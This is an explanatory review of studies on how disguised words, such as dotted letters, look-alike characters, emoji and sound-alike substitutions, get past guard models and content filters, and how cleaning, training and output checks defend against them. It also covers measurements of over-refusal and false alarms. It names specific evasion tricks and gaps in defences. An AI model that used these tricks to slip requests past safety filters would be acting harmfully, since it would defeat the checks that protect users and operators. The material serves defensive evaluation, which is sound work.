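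A study of translated requests gives stronger evidence that poor comprehension can look like safety. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave ten models harmful requests together with a web page to consult. The four smallest models appeared safer in languages they had seen less of, with the share of harmful answers falling from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7% in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

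The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, to summarise the goal of each request in English. The small models managed this for 99.2% of the English requests but for no more than 48.4% in any of the four other languages. When they understood a request, they gave harmful answers about as often as in English, and the rate fell only when they did not understand it. The researchers estimate that refusals stayed at about a quarter of all answers, while answers that failed to carry out the task rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. The two results are consistent, but they do not prove that misunderstanding caused the drop in harmful answers, because an automated judge sorted the answers and comprehension was tested separately.

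A high refusal rate can mislead in the same way. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, sent harmful and harmless requests on similar topics to four small models. One model refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones in plain text, but 99% of both when they were disguised. A test with only harmful requests would have recorded a small improvement. Most of the increase in refusals of harmless requests came from instructions that announced the disguise, since the model refused 83% of them when the same instructions accompanied plain text. The two versions in a matched pair therefore need the same instructions as well as the same message.

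### Checking that the word got through

The pizza chain could check whether its target model understands each disguised order by asking it, in a separate conversation, what food the order requests. If the chain then discarded every order the model misunderstood, the disguise would affect which orders remained. For example, if dots made long orders unreadable, only short ones would be left, and the result might not hold for the rest.

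Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, dealt with this problem by reporting both results. They compared refusals when they translated different parts of a harmful request. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference was 5.3 percentage points in both Spanish and Chinese. Among requests the model had understood in both versions, it was 4.6 points in Spanish and 6.0 in Chinese. Misunderstanding therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the researchers treat the smaller sample only as a check on the main result.

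Many guard models return only a verdict, so the chain can't ask them what a message means. It can, however, send two orders, "Add p.i.n.e.a.p.p.l.e to my pizza" and "Add m.u.s.h.r.o.o.m.s to my pizza", and compare the verdicts. A guard model that blocks the pineapple and allows the mushrooms must have recovered at least part of the word. If it blocks both, it is probably reacting to the dots. If it allows both but blocks pineapple in plain text, it most likely failed to read the word, though it may have read it and treated the strange spelling as a joke.

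## What is known from deployed filters and real messages

In most of the tests described so far, researchers chose which words to disguise and how. Records from working services could show which disguises people use and how often they succeed. Companies publish few of these records, and most of what they publish concerns false alarms.

### Providers' documentation

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) found in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails* that character-level disguises could defeat six guard systems, including a production service. Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* describes a service that looks for attempts to get around a system's rules, including those that use "character transformation", but warns that the service may miss attacks or flag legitimate prompts.

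Meta changed how its detector splits text. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the modified tokeniser resists inserted spaces and fragmented tokens. At a 1% false alarm rate, the new model caught 97.5% of the attacks in a private English test, compared with 21.2% for its predecessor. However, Meta credits this improvement to a new training objective and gives no separate result for text with added spaces. The model also looks only for attempts to override instructions, so it should let an order for "p.i.n.e.a.p.p.l.e" through even if it recognises the word.

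Amazon's word filter blocks only exact matches, but its content filters are more flexible. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a Standard tier that can handle altered text, such as typing errors. The current documentation, AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, calls this tier "more robust" than the older Classic tier but doesn't give a miss rate for altered text. Businesses choose between the tiers, so two chatbots that use the same Amazon product may treat a misspelling like "pineaple" differently.

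Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* states that Google's filter does not decode ciphers or computer encodings such as Base64. The overview does not mention emoji or inserted full stops, which are not encodings of this kind. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* announce better detection or fewer false alarms several times in 2026, but no entry up to 21 October mentions misspellings, emoji or stray characters. An update might still have improved how the filter handles them.

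Test results can quickly go out of date. According to the same notes, Google made version 3 of the filter the stable version in most regions in September 2026, and customers who had chosen to follow the stable version moved to it automatically. If the pizza chain had tested its filter in the spring, its results might describe a version it no longer uses. Google's Perspective API, the subject of several tests above, will close on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

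### Five hundred comments from RedNote

In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) built a test from disguises that people had invented themselves. They collected comments from the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu (RedNote) in which the writer had replaced a word with something that sounded like it. They discarded duplicates, advertisements and comments that were unclear without context.

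Three native speakers labelled each comment independently and discussed their disagreements, and two project leaders checked the results. The final collection, PCR-ToxiCN, has 500 comments. Half of them are harmless according to the paper's detailed breakdown, although its abstract describes them all as offensive.

| What replaced the word | Offensive | Harmless | A harmless example |
|---|---|---|---|
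| Other Chinese characters | 169 | 183 | "Miss Li" (li jie) for "understand" (li jie) |
| Latin letters | 50 | 37 | the English word "eye" for "love" (ai) |
| Digits | 13 | 19 | "88" (ba ba) for "bye-bye" (bai bai) |
| A mixture | 18 | 11 | "1" for "one", and "chicken" (ji) for part of "chance" (ji hui) |

All these disguises are phonetic, so they are much closer to emoji chosen for their sound, such as those for "rice bunny", than to full stops or line breaks inside a word.

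Guo and colleagues asked general-purpose models to label the comments. The table shows six of the seven models, with rates in percent.

| Model | Offensive comments missed | Harmless comments flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56 | 2 | 0.597 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 6 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58 | 8 | 0.559 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 42 | 15 | 0.662 |
| QwQ 32B | 43 | 14 | 0.670 |
| o3-mini | 46 | 8 | 0.672 |

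o3-mini labelled 73% of all the comments correctly, compared with 50% for a filter that flags every comment. The models look worse when measured by F1, because it doesn't count harmless comments that are correctly let through. Even the best F1 score is hardly higher than the 0.667 that flagging every comment would get.

The models had the most trouble when writers replaced words with other Chinese characters. Qwen2.5 72B had an F1 score of 0.574 on these comments and 0.891 on those with Latin letters, probably in part because the replacement characters can form an ordinary sentence. In one comment, an insult had become "This building is sheltered from the wind." When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B both called it a plain description. The sentence has no visible oddities, such as full stops inside words, that a filter could learn to flag.

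Step-by-step instructions made all five models that received them miss more comments. In Qwen2.5 72B, the miss rate rose from 42% to 53% while the false alarm rate fell from 15% to 6%, so the increase in misses came partly from the model flagging fewer comments overall. Supplying the pronunciation in Latin letters cut GPT-4o's miss rate from 56% to 50%, which suggests that the model had sometimes not taken into account how a comment would sound.

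Real comments also contain word changes that generated ones tend to leave out. *ToxiCloakCN*, described above, used a program to find similar-sounding replacements, and Guo and colleagues argue that such programs produce simple, predictable disguises. People also use words that sound only roughly alike, including words that are easy to confuse in some regional accents. They alter harmless words too, as a joke or through a typing error, and tests that alter only toxic posts don't cover these changes.

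The collection has no undisguised version of each comment, so it cannot show how many misses the disguise caused. The researchers also did not run the same models on generated disguises to check whether the real ones were harder. They reworded the longer comments to avoid copyright problems, so the text is not entirely natural. They collected only publicly visible comments, which excludes any that RedNote's moderators or filters had already removed, so the collection may over-represent disguises that work.

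### When most prompts are harmless

Half the comments in PCR-ToxiCN are offensive, but harmful prompts are usually a small minority of what a chatbot receives. When they are that rare, most of the prompts a filter blocks can be harmless, as in the earlier pizza chain example. The filter's precision, which is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, is then below half.

Suppose the pizza chain receives 100,000 prompts, 3% of which break its rule against pineapple, and its filter catches 90% of those. The table compares two possible false alarm rates. All the numbers are invented.

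| | 1% false alarm rate | 10% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts caught, of 3,000 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Safe prompts flagged, of 97,000 | 970 | 9,700 |
| Precision | 74% | 22% |

The filter catches the same orders in both cases, but at the higher rate, almost four in five of the customers it blocks have done nothing wrong.

The pattern is similar in real prompts. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) compared its small Polish guard models with several others on 3,000 prompts drawn at random from conversations with Polish language models. Annotators then checked the flagged prompts against each guard model's own definition of unsafe content. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

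| Guard model | Prompts flagged | Correctly | Wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B | 85 | 66 | 19 | 78% |
| Bielik Guard 0.5B | 89 | 67 | 22 | 75% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 14% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 581 | 66 | 515 | 11% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 495 | 8% |

Bielik Guard 0.1B, HerBERT-PL-Guard and Qwen3Guard made almost the same number of correct detections, so the large differences in their precision come from false alarms. The comparison is imperfect because the definitions of unsafe content differ and Bielik Guard's developers ran the test.

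Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, quote these precision figures but report very different results from their own tests. On PolyGuard-PL, a set of mostly machine-translated prompts, HerBERT-PL-Guard scored an F1 of 0.816 and Bielik Guard 0.1B scored 0.475. They note that 43.7% of these prompts are harmful, compared with a few percent in the real traffic. A guard model that flags many prompts can therefore do well on PolyGuard-PL but badly on real traffic.

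The share of harmful prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because it does not in itself affect the false alarm rate. HerBERT-PL-Guard wrongly flagged 7.0% of the safe prompts in PolyGuard-PL and Bielik Guard flagged 19.7%, whereas on real traffic Bielik Guard had the lower false alarm rate. The two tests probably contained different kinds of safe prompts. PolyGuard-PL's labels also follow categories close to those HerBERT-PL-Guard was trained on, and Górski and colleagues had adjusted Bielik Guard's thresholds for flagging a prompt.

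Results for the guard model Baszta show how misleading a test without safe prompts can be. When its developers set its thresholds using 520 harmful prompts, it had an F1 score of 0.93 on those prompts but flagged every safe text in a separate test. After they reset the thresholds using both safe and harmful texts, it flagged 5.5% of the safe ones.

Even a false alarm rate well below 1% can matter to a large service. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters, reports that an earlier system refused 0.38% of production traffic, and that this refusal rate and the computing power it needed limited its use. The paper reports that the newer system refuses 0.05%, which reduces refusals from 380 to 50 per 100,000 requests. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so there could be fewer false alarms than refusals.

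### Missing alerts

Precision is a poor measure of how many disguised terms get past a filter. Suppose 300 of the chain's 3,000 orders for pineapple are disguised and all of them get through. If the filter still catches 90% of the plain orders and has a 1% false alarm rate, its precision falls only from 74% to 71%, which the chain would probably not notice.

The Polish comparison has the same limitation. To save work, annotators checked only prompts that at least one guard model had flagged. Nobody checked prompts whose disguises got past every model, so Wróbel and colleagues report no miss rates for real traffic.

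Laboratory results suggest that Bielik Guard would miss some disguised prompts. The researchers altered its test texts in 15 ways, including changes to accents, capitals and spacing. A version of the 0.1B model trained on less data found 81% of the harmful labels in the original texts but only 62% in the altered ones. Its false alarms barely increased, so counting wrongly flagged prompts would not have revealed this drop.

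A log of blocked prompts undercounts disguises for the same reason. Suppose customers send the chain 1,000 plain orders for pineapple and 100 with full stops between the letters, and the filter catches 900 of the plain orders and 40 of the dotted ones. Dotted orders make up 9% of the total but only 4% of the log. If the chain improves the filter so that it catches 80 of the dotted orders, the log will contain twice as many of them, even though customers are sending the same orders.

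Google Cloud says Model Armor discards the prompts it has analysed unless the customer switches on logging. It also checks each prompt separately and keeps no conversation history, so it cannot connect a blocked order with a retyped version sent a few seconds later. The chain could connect the two if it kept its own records.

To measure misses directly, the chain would have to read a random sample of the prompts its filter had passed. In the invented example with a 1% false alarm rate, the 96,330 passed prompts would include 300 orders for pineapple, so the chain would have to read about 3,200 prompts to find ten missed orders. If one missed order in ten were disguised, the sample would contain about one disguised order.

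Few published counts show how often each type of disguise is used. Graham-Cumming could count the tricks in 28 million spam messages because he had the messages. The documentation from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta described above contains no such count for prompts, so outsiders cannot learn from it which disguises people use most or which usually succeed.

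## Trials of defences: cleaning the text, training on disguises and reading for meaning

A company that doesn't know which disguises its users prefer can try to undo as many as possible before the filter checks a message. It can also train the filter on disguised text, use a stronger model as the filter, or check the chatbot's answers as well as the questions. Researchers have tested all these defences, but seldom against disguises the developers had not planned for.

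### Six cleaning steps

No single cleaning step undoes every disguise. The table shows which step turns each disguised form back into "pineapple" and what else that step can do.

| What the customer types | Step that recovers the word | A possible side effect |
|---|---|---|
| ｐｉｎｅａｐｐｌｅ (full-width letters) | Unicode normalisation | "1½ pizzas" becomes "11/2 pizzas" |
| "pineapple" with a zero-width space inside | deleting invisible characters | some Persian words change their meaning |
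| "pineapple" with a Cyrillic а | folding look-alike letters | the Russian word сор ("litter") becomes "cop" |
| p.i.n.e.a.p.p.l.e | joining single letters | "U.S." becomes "US", or "us" in lower case |
| pine apple | joining neighbouring words | "pine apple crates" triggers the filter |
| 🍍 | naming emoji | any other meaning of the emoji disappears |

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard forms of text. Two of them, NFC and NFD, standardize characters that can be encoded in more than one equivalent way. For example, the "é" in "café" may be a single code point or a plain "e" followed by an accent, and a filter that searches for one will miss the other. The broader forms, NFKC and NFKD, also replace stylistic variants such as full-width letters and superscripts with ordinary characters, and the Consortium suggests them for loose matching.

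None of the four forms removes full stops, spaces or line breaks inside "pineapple", because they leave plain English letters, digits and basic punctuation unchanged. The pineapple emoji also stays, because it has no simpler equivalent. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text", because formatting can carry meaning, as it does in "1½".

Deleting invisible characters restores a word that contains a zero-width space, but some languages need such characters. In Persian, a zero-width non-joiner keeps two letters from connecting. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) gives the example of a word meaning "names of" without this character and "a letter" with it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is also wrong without the non-joiner, and the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka needs a related character, the zero-width joiner, to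 display correctly.

Emoji need joiners as well. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Emoji* (2026), the pirate flag consists of a black flag, a joiner and a skull and crossbones. Without the joiner, it appears as two separate emoji.

For user names, web addresses and other identifiers, the Unicode Consortium recommends allowing joiners only where they normally affect how a word looks. This rule would keep the joiner in the Persian word but reject one in "pineapple", because printed Latin letters don't connect. A filter could use the same rule, although the consortium did not write it for whole messages. Joiners are rare, so the check would add little delay.

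*Stringalign* (2026), a paper on a tool for evaluating transcription software, explains that look-alike letters need a separate step because normalisation cannot give them the same code point. It points to the Unicode Consortium's published lists of such characters. A program that uses the main list breaks each character into its parts, deletes invisible characters, replaces the rest with standard representatives and breaks up the result again. Two strings count as look-alikes if they produce the same final result, which the consortium calls a skeleton.

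Skeletons are meant only for comparing strings, and they distort the text by, for instance, turning the digit 1 into a lower-case L. A keyword filter can search them if it converts its blocked words in the same way, but a guard model would receive distorted text. The Unicode Consortium also cautions that a simple test for look-alikes will flag many legitimate words in Latin or Cyrillic. The pizza chain could reduce these problems by folding only words that mix alphabets. That would catch "pineapple" with one Cyrillic letter and leave сор unchanged, but it would miss a word written entirely in look-alikes, such as the Cyrillic imitation of "scope" that the standard uses as an example.

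The order of the steps matters too. The developer paultendo reports in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that the look-alike list and NFKC replace 31 characters differently. For example, NFKC changes the long s of old books (ſ) to "s", but the list changes it to "f", so the result depends on which step comes first.

To repair spacing, a program can find runs of single letters separated by the same mark and join them, which recovers "p.i.n.e.a.p.p.l.e". The cleaning sequence in *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, also collapses whitespace. This can turn a line break between "pine" and "apple" into a space, but leaves two words. To catch them, the chain's filter would have to try joining neighbouring words. If it joined words across spaces but not commas, it would allow a customer's message about planting "pine, apple and cherry trees" but still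 block a question about pine apple crates.

The last step replaces each emoji with its name. Single emoji have a formal name that never changes and a short name that can, while sequences such as the pirate flag have only a short name. The pirate flag is a black flag and a skull linked by a joiner, so a program must name emoji before it deletes joiners, or it will name the two parts separately. Naming recovers "pineapple" from 🍍 but not from a tree followed by an apple. It also gives each emoji a single meaning, although the Unicode Consortium says emoji add "useful ambiguity" to messages. Some people use 🍍 for a complicated relationship, so the chain might wrongly block "My love life is 🍍, send a large margherita."

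Even when each emoji is replaced with its correct name, a filter may not block the prompt. In Cui and colleagues' tests, several target models still gave harmful answers after this replacement.

### A trial of cleaning in Polish

Górski and colleagues measured how cleaning the text affected Baszta, their Polish guard model. Their program replaces Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes with Latin letters, joins spaced-out letters, shortens runs of repeated letters and converts digits used in place of letters back into those letters. It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged. They altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and ran the guard model on them with and without cleaning.

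They scored the results with F1, which is twice the number of correct detections divided by the sum of that doubled number, the misses and the false alarms. The pizza chain's invented filter, with 88 detections, 12 misses and 7 false alarms, would score 176 ÷ 195, or 0.90. Baszta has five categories (hate, vulgarity, sex, crime and self-harm), and the macro F1 score, which is the average over all five, was 0.496 on the unaltered prompts.

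| Alteration | Macro F1, not cleaned | Macro F1, cleaned | Decisions changed, not cleaned | Decisions changed, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike letters | 0.477 | 0.496 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Digits for letters | 0.415 | 0.471 | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Inserted spaces | 0.409 | 0.485 | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 | 0.476 | 14.6% | 3.0% |
| Missing accents | 0.486 | 0.486 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
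| Heavy combination | 0.343 | 0.426 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 | 0.473 | 8.7% | 3.0% |

The last two columns count decisions on single categories that differed from those on the unaltered prompt. Cleaning recovered about three-quarters of the average loss in F1, and a little more for inserted spaces, but only about half of the loss from the heavy combination. Górski and colleagues don't explain this, but one disguise may prevent the program from detecting another. For example, a rule that joins single letters could fail once some of the letters have become digits. The program deliberately does not restore missing accents, since it cannot determine with certainty where they belonged.

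Three of the alterations (look-alikes, digits and missing accents) were also in Baszta's training data, and the researchers wrote the cleaning program to reverse changes they had made themselves. They call this a "partly closed loop" and accept that the test doesn't show how well the defence would work against someone who adapts to it. For example, a rule for "p i n e a p p l e" might not work on "pi nea pple".

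The test set also limits the result. About 97% of the prompts count as crime and only four as vulgar, yet vulgarity makes up a fifth of the macro score. All 520 prompts are harmful, so the trial cannot show whether cleaning makes harmless messages look harmful, which is the main risk with a rule that joins words or deletes characters.

Cleaning may also have helped because the task depended heavily on vocabulary. A simple classifier that weighs words and short strings of letters scored 0.462 on the unaltered prompts, not far behind Baszta's 0.496. Disguises might do less harm to a guard model that relies less on particular words, so cleaning might also help it less.

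### Training on disguised text

Cleaning a detector's training data can weaken it. *DeBERTa-ConPara* reports that cleaning worked well on the texts the detector had to classify, but that cleaning the training data removed disguised examples it could have learned from. The final version trains on raw text and cleans only the texts it classifies. The cleaning added negligible delay.

Oblakov and colleagues relied on training alone for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, which has no cleaning step. Their training set of 464,092 examples included 38,729 that covered eight kinds of disguise. They disguised both safe and harmful text, which should discourage the model from treating the disguise itself as evidence of harm.

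It still flagged 500 of 3,599 altered safe requests (13.9%), compared with 69 of 4,234 unaltered ones (1.6%). The altered requests were made from 450 harder ones, which had a 5.3% false alarm rate before alteration, so the disguises multiplied that rate by about two and a half. A second testing program counted 475 flagged altered requests instead of 500, so small differences between these rates mean little.

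The next table shows the errors for some of the alterations. The false alarm rate in the "None" row is for the 450 harder requests.

| Alteration | In the training data | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| All lower case | no | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | no | 7.0% | 17.3% |
| Random capitals | yes | 13.6% | 19.3% |
| Symbols in place of letters | yes | 12.2% | 12.7% |
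| Wrong keyboard layout | yes | 12.5% | 26.2% |

The service could avoid the problem with capital letters by converting every request to lower case first. Requests in capitals, random capitals and lower case would then all become the same text, and the model would miss 4.6% of the harmful ones and flag 3.3% of the safe ones. This step would deal with random capitals better than the 6,163 training examples did.

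Text typed with the wrong keyboard layout is harder to handle. A customer who types "pineapple" with the keyboard set to Russian gets "зштуфззду". An early version of the model was trained on a slightly different conversion from the one in the test, with punctuation in place of a few Cyrillic letters. It missed 67.5% of the harmful requests in this form. The released version missed 12.5%, after the developers matched the two conversions and changed the mix of disguises. Other parts of the model changed too, so the mismatch may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result suggests that training on one version of a disguise may not prepare a model for a similar one.

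The developers also found that reducing one kind of error tended to increase the other. The last change before release cut false alarms on wrong-layout requests from 35.8% to 26.2%, but misses rose from 6.1% to 12.5%. A later round of training aimed at false alarms lowered that rate to 22.2%, and lowered the rate on a public set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 61% to 20%. But misses on disguised harmful requests rose from 9.7% to 11.6%, and the developers rejected the new version.

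A pizza chain might have accepted that trade-off, but a service where weapons are a concern might not have. None of the six later rounds of extra training data improved both error rates. Every version had 0.6 billion parameters, so the experiments can't show whether better data or a larger model would have removed the trade-off.

### Tests that the developers have not seen

Adding more rules or examples helps with disguises that the developers have thought of. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) shows how much this knowledge can matter in a related task, where attackers plant text to influence a model's answer. A text cleaner written with knowledge of the test's Unicode tricks cut their success rate from 36.2% to 2.3%, while another cleaner cut it only to 25.2%.

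Guard models can also do much worse on new prompts. The best of the ten that Young tested, Qwen3Guard-8B, labelled 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 new ones. The new prompts mostly used professional or research settings to make harmful requests look legitimate. They did not disguise individual words, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of emoji or stray characters.

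It also needs some adjustment because roughly 500 of the public prompts were safe, but only ten of the new ones were. A guard model that lets nearly everything through will therefore score much better on the public set even if it is equally poor at spotting harm in both. The table shows results for four models on the harmful prompts alone. The shares are calculated from the published totals and given as ranges because Young does not report separate results for the ten safe new prompts.

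| Guard model | Public prompts correct | New prompts correct | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were much worse at recognising harm in the new prompts. Llama Guard's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, so the fall came from the mix of prompts. The two models with the highest public scores, which a buyer would naturally have chosen, had the most misleading scores.

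Young suggests that some models may have seen the public prompts during training, but acknowledges that the results don't prove it. The new prompts may be harder. He also wrote them himself, which could favour the kinds of framing he expected to work. There are only 145 of them, so the margin of error is about eight points.

A similar test for disguised text should change only the disguise. One team could train a filter on pineapple orders broken up with full stops and spaces, and another could test it on the same orders broken up with hyphens and line breaks. Any extra errors would then come from the unfamiliar disguise.

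### Checking the original as well as the cleaned text

Cleaning can remove evidence, so *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting the original text alongside the cleaned version and raising an alert when cleaning has removed control or formatting characters. The benefit has not been measured and would depend on what the service did with the two results.

A service could use HiveTraceGuard-Pro to check both a request typed in capitals and a lower-case copy, and block the request if the model flagged either. As a rough estimate from the model's results, this would miss at most 4.6% of harmful requests, the miss rate for the lower-case copies alone. But it would wrongly flag at least 17.3% of safe ones, because every false alarm on the capitals would remain. Checking only the lower-case copy would keep false alarms at 3.3%.

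A difference between the original and cleaned versions is also weak evidence of bad intent, because ordinary Persian text and many emoji contain characters that a crude cleaner removes. The service could use the difference to decide which messages to check more closely, and skip the second check when cleaning changes nothing.

### A stronger model as the filter

A larger guard model might recognise a disguised word without any cleaning. Oblakov and colleagues measured both the speed and the errors of the guard models they compared. The table gives each model's median delay per request, the share of altered harmful requests it missed, and the share of harmful chatbot replies it missed. The replies were in undisguised Russian.

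| Guard model | Delay (milliseconds) | Altered requests missed | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 153 | 15% | 26% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 97 | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 37 | 21% | 39% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 72 | 21% | 43% |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 17 | 31% | 49% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 14 | 13% | 16% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 63 | 38% | 66% |

Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard model to the largest cut misses on altered requests by six percentage points but quadrupled the delay, adding a tenth of a second. A chatbot usually takes much longer than that to write an answer, so the cost of running the larger model may matter more than the wait. The delays also depend heavily on the set-up. HiveTraceGuard-Pro took 14 milliseconds in this comparison and 33 in another.

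A service could run the larger model only on messages that cleaning had changed. If cleaning changed one message in twenty, running Qwen3Guard 0.6B on every message and the 8B model on the changed ones would take about 45 milliseconds per message on average. This would not help with disguises that the cleaner missed.

A large model may still fail to read a particular disguise. The HiveTraceGuard-Pro team considered using a model with 32 billion parameters to teach their small one, but the larger model flagged 82.7% of safe wrong-layout requests in a subset of the tests. The small model, which had trained on that disguise, flagged 25.3%. Extra guidance doesn't reliably help general-purpose models either. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding warnings about disguises or providing images of the text helped some models and hurt others.

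Language models used as filters can also answer a message instead of classifying it. Young found that Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%. The pizza chain's filter, for example, might respond to an order with a recipe. A service has to decide what happens to the order in that case, or limit the model to two outputs, "safe" and "unsafe".

### Checking the answer

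A filter that checks the chatbot's answer may not need to decode the customer's message. If the chatbot correctly interprets "p.i.n.e.a.p.p.l.e" and replies "Your pineapple pizza is on its way", the filter can find the blocked word in plain text. There may be nothing to block if the chatbot misinterprets the order. But a reply such as "Done, I've added it" doesn't contain the word, so the filter would also need to see the order. A customer could also keep the word out of the reply by asking the chatbot to answer in emoji.

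The table above gives little reason to rely on output checks alone, because all seven guard models missed a larger share of the harmful replies than of the altered requests. The comparison is rough. The test included only 61 harmful replies, and the models saw them without the original requests, which a guard model could read in normal use.

Checking both requests and replies can catch more than one check alone. If Qwen3Guard 8B missed 15% of disguised requests and 26% of the harmful replies to them, and the misses were unrelated, only about 4% would get past both checks. If it failed on the same subjects each time, up to 15% could get past both. Measuring the benefit would require sending the same requests through the input filter, the target model and the output check.

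The second check adds its own false alarms. HiveTraceGuard-Pro wrongly flagged 4.3% of the safe replies in a set that its developers had used while building it. In a separate set of conversations, which they had reserved and tested only once, after finishing the model, it flagged 40 of 71 safe replies, many of them written in character as part of a role-play. Oblakov and colleagues had classed more than half of those 40 as safe refusals, in which the chatbot simply declined a request.
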